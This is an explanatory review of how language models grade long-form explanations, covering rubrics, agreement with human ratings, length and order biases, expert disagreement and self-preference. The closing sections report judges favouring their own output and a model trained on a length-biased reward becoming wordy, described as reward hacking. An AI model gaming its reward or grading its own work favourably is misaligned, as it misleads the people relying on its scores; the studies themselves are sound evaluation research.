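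A general rubric applies the same criteria to every question, while a question-specific rubric lists what a good answer to one question should contain. Specialists can write these lists. The Chinese part of *LFQA-E* uses exam questions for which teachers and professors wrote the marking schemes.

Language models can also write grading rubrics. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* describes how this is done automatically for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 computer science questions from real users. Claude Opus 4 collects candidate points for each question, and a later step merges them into one list. The rubric covers only content, so style and structure don't affect whether an answer meets it. But an automatic rubric can repeat a popular mistake, just as a list of facts drawn from search results can.

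Dividing the grading into more steps doesn't necessarily help. RAND, a US research organization, compared several automatic grading methods and found that giving the model a single rubric reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases this was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Splitting up the criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. More detailed instructions did help in Xian and colleagues' tests. The two findings are compatible if models grade better with detailed criteria but do worse when they consider each criterion in isolation.

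### How often do judges agree with people?

Xian and colleagues collected 5,236 answers from seven models to questions from three datasets. People rated 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings:

| Method | ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | ANTIQUE (open questions from Yahoo! Answers) | WikiEval (questions about Wikipedia pages) |
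|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, general instructions | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

ANTIQUE is the closest of the three to ELI5, but its 0.85 is probably less encouraging than it looks. The paper calls this figure an average, but the correlations for the seven models' answers average only 0.71. The 0.85 is probably the correlation across all the answers together. It would then partly reflect the judge's ability to detect that some models generally write better than others, which is easier than telling apart two answers from the same model.

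Judges do less well when they have to choose between similar answers. *LFQA-E* tests 17 methods on 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of answers. The English part, 1,026 questions and 6,130 pairs, comes from recent posts on the ELI5 forum. Its developers deliberately chose pairs that are hard to separate, such as forum replies with similar numbers of votes. Each judge also sees a reference answer that experts have checked, and can call a tie. These are some of the results on the English part:

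| Method | Agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | 42.8% |
| ROUGE | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.5% |
| Auto-J 6B, a small model trained for grading | 66.8% |

o1-mini had the highest accuracy in the main test, at 60.9% averaged over English and Chinese. GPT-5 reached 62.5% in a separate comparison. Judges lose accuracy partly because they almost never call a tie. Even GPT-4o, the best of seven models at recognizing ties, caught only 9.2% of those in English and 14.6% of those in Chinese. Most other mistakes came from failing to identify the key points or to penalize false and irrelevant statements.

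*LFQA-E* also tested the judges on the expert comparisons that Xu and colleagues collected in 2023. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 70.0% of these, GPT-5 on 68.9% and Qwen2.5 32B on 74.2%. In the 2023 study, always picking the longer answer matched 68% of the experts' choices. The set is small and the two tests may not have used the same pairs, but there is little sign that GPT-5 was better than the length rule.

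Jahan and colleagues compared judges with an even simpler method, the logistic regression that predicts preferences from nine features. On roughly 1,400 pairs, the regression chose the preferred answer 68.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o, 68.4% for Llama 4 Scout and 68.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With so few pairs, a gap of about one point could easily be due to chance. Giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine qualities raised its accuracy only to 69.8%.

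Judges may be better at recognizing good explanations than these results suggest. Most of these preferences come from forum votes, which are partly accidental, and no judge can predict the accidental part. The regression is also only partly independent of language models, because many of its scores came from them. It could inherit a preference for length from those scores, although Jahan and colleagues describe it as free of length and order biases.

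### Length, order and spelling

A judge's scores can also depend on features unrelated to the quality of an explanation. Xian and colleagues sorted answers into five groups by length and found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 were less likely to give longer answers low scores, a pattern the human ratings didn't show. On ANTIQUE, the judges' scores rose more steeply with length than people's did. Xian and colleagues write in their introduction that LLM judges have no significant length bias, but they report one in their results and conclusion. With detailed instructions, GPT-4o also tended to give higher scores to answers with rarer words, so the instructions that improved its overall agreement may have made it more responsive to sophisticated vocabulary.

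Model judges also agreed with people less on questions that needed evidence or personal experience. They were slightly better at judging whether an answer was informative than whether it was correct, possibly because they miss factual errors.

Jahan and colleagues found a similar length effect in pairwise choices. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human preference, it chose the longer answer in 248 of 419 pairs (59%). Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the longer answer in 57% of its disagreements and Llama 4 Scout in 54%.

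Swapping the order of the two answers lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2.0 points and Llama's by 1.7, and raised GPT-4o's by 0.5. These small changes may understate how often the order affected a judge's choice. If swapping the answers turns 100 correct choices into mistakes and 100 mistakes into correct choices, accuracy stays the same even though 200 choices changed.

Judges can also be inconsistent across three answers. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A, its preferences form a cycle and can't produce a ranking. The test covered only cases where the first two choices implied an order, so random choices would produce a cycle half the time. GPT-4o produced a cycle in 4.7% of tests, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%.

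When Jahan and colleagues altered letters in important words while trying to keep the text readable, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by a surprisingly large 10.7% in relative terms. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 2.6%. Misspellings make an answer slightly worse, so a judge has some reason to react to them, but they shouldn't often determine which explanation is better.

### Judging answers that run to many pages

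ELI5 answers fit on one page, but research agents now write reports of ten pages or more. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench to test judges on long texts. Its 1,966 texts average about 9,250 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews, stories and long chains of reasoning. Experts' scores, rankings and choices serve as the correct verdicts.

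Chen and colleagues tested eight judges with up to four kinds of instructions. Average accuracy over all 32 combinations was 56.4%, and the best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.4%. Leaving out the stories, which had no references, the averages were:

| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and text only | 52.6% |
| A rubric | 55.4% |
| A reference | 58.7% |
| A reference and a rubric | 57.9% |

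About three-quarters of the gain from references came from one dataset, where they raised the judge's accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%. On that dataset, the judge only had to decide whether the final answer to a problem was correct, which is closer to grading a factoid question than an explanation. Rubrics helped most with one set of research reports, raising accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%, but lowered it on medical reviews.

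Two cases show how a long text can mislead a judge. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long but gave the uncertain orientation only a few sentences. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. In the other case, Qwen3-Max confused two streaming technologies with similar names and gave a report on the wrong one 8.85, while people gave it 5.37.

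Some judges' preferences depended heavily on the order of the two texts. On pairs of stories, GPT-4o mini changed its preference 78.7% of the time when the researchers swapped the texts. Random verdicts would change only half the time, so this judge was mostly choosing by position. Kimi K2.6 changed its preference on 10.6% of the same pairs. GPT-5.2 changed its preference 46.0% of the time on stories and 55.6% on medical reviews.

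Judges were less accurate on longer texts in some datasets but not in others, so length alone didn't explain their low accuracy. Chen and colleagues think the kind of judgment required also matters. Some judges also refused to grade certain texts, or the texts exceeded their input limits. The researchers counted these failures as mistakes, so a low score doesn't always reflect bad judgment.

### When experts disagree with each other

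A judge can't agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a 2026 study from the Allen Institute for AI, examines this problem using ScholarQA-CS2. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each report on four metrics, and the overall score is their average:

| Metric | What the judge calculates |
|---|---|
| Answer recall | Share of the rubric's points that the report covers |
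| Answer relevance | Share of paragraphs that directly address the question |
| Citation precision | Share of citations that fully or partly support their claims |
| Citation recall | Share of claims that their citations fully support |

The researchers hired five experts, four with a PhD and one with a master's degree. For each of 200 questions, two experts read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes. This produced 600 pairs of reports.

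The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of the pairs, and the judge agreed with the experts on 51.6%. The experts' figure is low partly because a tie against a preference counts as a full disagreement. The paper says that half credit for such cases would raise it to 82.9%, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most. The 82.9% figure would be consistent with full credit, in which case the experts made opposite choices on about 17% of the pairs.

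The researchers then measured how well the judge ordered whole systems and individual reports. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other:

| Comparison | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Six systems, by average score | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The same systems without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Individual reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

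Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means that the judge and the experts order 70% of pairs the same way, and 0.25 means 62.5%. The judge was therefore better at ranking systems than individual reports, but only modestly until the researchers removed Elicit, a commercial research assistant. The experts rated Elicit's reports lower than the judge did, perhaps because the researchers had changed the reports' formatting. But leaving out a system because it causes disagreement makes the result look better, and with only six systems, a single one can change the correlation a lot.

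The experts' overall preferences were a poor test of the four metrics. To get a better one, the researchers asked experts to rate each quality separately. Four "near-experts" did this for existing questions close to their field. In another test, five "deep experts" wrote their own questions about topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often the judge's scores agreed with the experts' overall preference, before the slash, and with their ratings of the same quality, after it:

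| Judge's score | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.0% / 66.7% | 57.3% / 58.7% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% / 43.3% | 22.7% / 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% / 58.3% | 25.3% / 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% / 50.0% | 49.3% / 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% / 63.3% | 49.3% / 53.3% |

Answer recall seems to be a very poor predictor of which report an expert prefers, but a much better predictor of which report the expert considers more complete. A metric can therefore measure what it is meant to without predicting which report people like. Agreement between the judge and the experts on citations also improved, to 75% for precision and 69% for recall, when they assessed the same claims instead of choosing their own.

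*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* concludes that judges agree with near-experts more than with deep experts, but the evidence is weak. The overall figures come from only 60 and 75 pairs, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance. The questions, some of the experts and one of the systems also changed between the two tests. A follow-up gives the conclusion some support. When experts reviewed cases where the judge disagreed with them about relevance, near-experts more often adopted the judge's answer, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective.

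One expert's preferences among reports mainly followed their own ratings of relevance and completeness, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims, so no single set of weights for the four metrics would match both.

The paper gives three pieces of advice for testing a judge:

- Use overall preferences to check how it ranks systems. To check a particular metric, have people rate that quality under the same instructions as the judge.
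- Report who the experts were, where they disagreed and which systems they compared. Agreement is higher if the systems differ widely in quality.
- Match the experts to the purpose. Testing detailed knowledge requires specialists, who can write their own questions, but near-experts may better represent general readers.

### Why a judge can rank systems well and single answers badly

Averaging can cancel out many mistakes. Suppose people prefer system A's answer to system B's on 60% of questions, and a judge matches their choice 65% of the time. If its mistakes have nothing to do with which system wrote the answer, it will choose system A's answer on this share of questions:

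0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53

More than a third of the judge's verdicts are wrong, but its slight lean toward system A becomes clear with enough questions:

| Number of questions | Chance that system A wins most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

This works only if the mistakes don't favor one system. Suppose instead that system B writes longer answers and every mistake the judge makes favors the longer answer. The judge still matches people 65% of the time, but now it chooses system A on only 25% of questions (60% minus 35%). It ranks the worse system first, and adding questions makes the wrong result look more certain.

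Systems with similar scores are also harder to rank. Xian and colleagues varied the temperature of GPT-4o, a setting that controls how random its output is. On ASQA, the ranking of ten systems never changed, and their average scores ranged from 3.0 to 8.7. On WikiEval, where the range was only 6.6 to 8.6, one system moved between second and sixth place.

### Are newer judges better?

Most of the models in these tests are now old:

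| Test | Main judges | Outdated? |
|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 | Yes |
| *LFQA-E* | GPT-4o, o1-mini, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Qwen2.5, with GPT-5 in one comparison | Yes |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | Yes |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and 5.1 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 | Partly, since some were recent in June 2026 |

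None of the five tests includes the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so their exact accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the best judges perform now. The tests show that a newer or larger model isn't automatically a better judge. GPT-5.2 was among the weakest judges on LongJudgeBench, and Qwen2.5 32B beat the 72B version on *LFQA-E*. In the Allen Institute's study, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with other models changed agreement with experts only slightly, from 51.8% to between 51.5% and 57.1%. Disagreement among the experts may hide some of the improvement.

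Training a model specifically to judge can help. *LFQA-E* trained a small Qwen model on the English questions without the correct verdicts, rewarding it for consistency across repeated attempts. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 66.5%. However, the model was trained and tested on the same questions, so it might improve less on new ones.

### Do judges prefer their own writing?

Developers often have to grade a model's answers with the same model or a closely related one. Xian and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 both write and judge answers. Each model gave its own answers a higher win rate than the other two judges did. In one comparison, Gemini's answers won 47% of the time when Gemini judged and 26% when either of the others did. All three judges still ranked Claude's answers first, so the bias affected the scores more than the ranking.

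Such gaps don't always show favoritism. If a judge has learned the false claim that bread goes stale only by drying out, it may write that in an answer and then approve it, but it would also approve the same claim from another model. A fair test needs to compare how the judge grades its own bad answers with how it grades equally bad answers from other models.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a cue by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list. When the judges didn't know which model had made each selection, they no longer favored their own. When the selections were labeled, judges gave higher scores to those labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another model's, even if the labels were false.

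Hiding the author's name may not be enough for ordinary answers, because a judge may recognize their style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favored their own output even when they graded it against a rubric. The bias was stronger when a judge recognized the output as its own, and it grew with length on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. A rubric limits what a judge should consider, but the judge still has to decide whether a vague or partial statement meets each point.

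Recent models still have this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that six models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and research planning (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), so the bias could be larger or smaller for explanations. But a judge with this bias would underrate good human answers, which is a particular concern for ELI5 because people wrote its reference answers.

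### What happens when a judge becomes a training reward?

A judge's biases have greater consequences if a model learns from its scores. Li and colleagues used a training method called GRPO, which compares the reward for each answer with the rewards for the model's other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely in future, and those with a negative one become less likely.

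This formula can magnify a small bias. Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 because they differ greatly in quality. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Now suppose four equally good answers get 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 because the scoring method slightly favors length. Their advantages are the same, so training pushes the model toward longer answers as strongly as it pushed the model toward better answers in the first case.

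Li and colleagues compared four rewards. Besides ROUGE-L, BERTScore and their own PrefBERT, they used a general reward model, which other researchers had trained on 80,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It scores an answer without a reference. The table shows results for models with 3 billion parameters. Word counts also cover the study's two other datasets, and the grades are averages out of 5 for ELI5 questions:

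| Reward | Words per answer | GPT-4's grade | People's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 194 | 3.90 | 3.31 |
| ROUGE-L | 182 | 3.66 | 3.40 |
| BERTScore | 180 | 3.79 | 2.95 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 4.09 | 3.55 |
| General reward model | 710 | 4.29 | 2.30 |

The general reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and by the 60th training step the answers had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 graded the resulting model the best of the five, but people graded it the worst and complained that it was wordy. Learning to satisfy the scoring method instead of doing the task well is called reward hacking. GPT-4's grades didn't reveal it, probably because GPT-4 also scored longer answers higher.

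Four of the researchers gave the human grades, on answers to 50 ELI5 questions. They couldn't see the models' names, but a 710-word answer is easy to recognize by its length. The paper's averages also contain an error, since PrefBERT's overall human grade of 3.36 is lower than its grade on each of the three datasets. These problems make PrefBERT's small lead over the untrained model uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the general reward model's drop of a full point.

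Training with PrefBERT may have encouraged formatting such as headings and lists, which appeared in 29% of answers before training and 81% after. The researchers often found formatted answers more readable, so some of the improvement in the human grades may have come from formatting.
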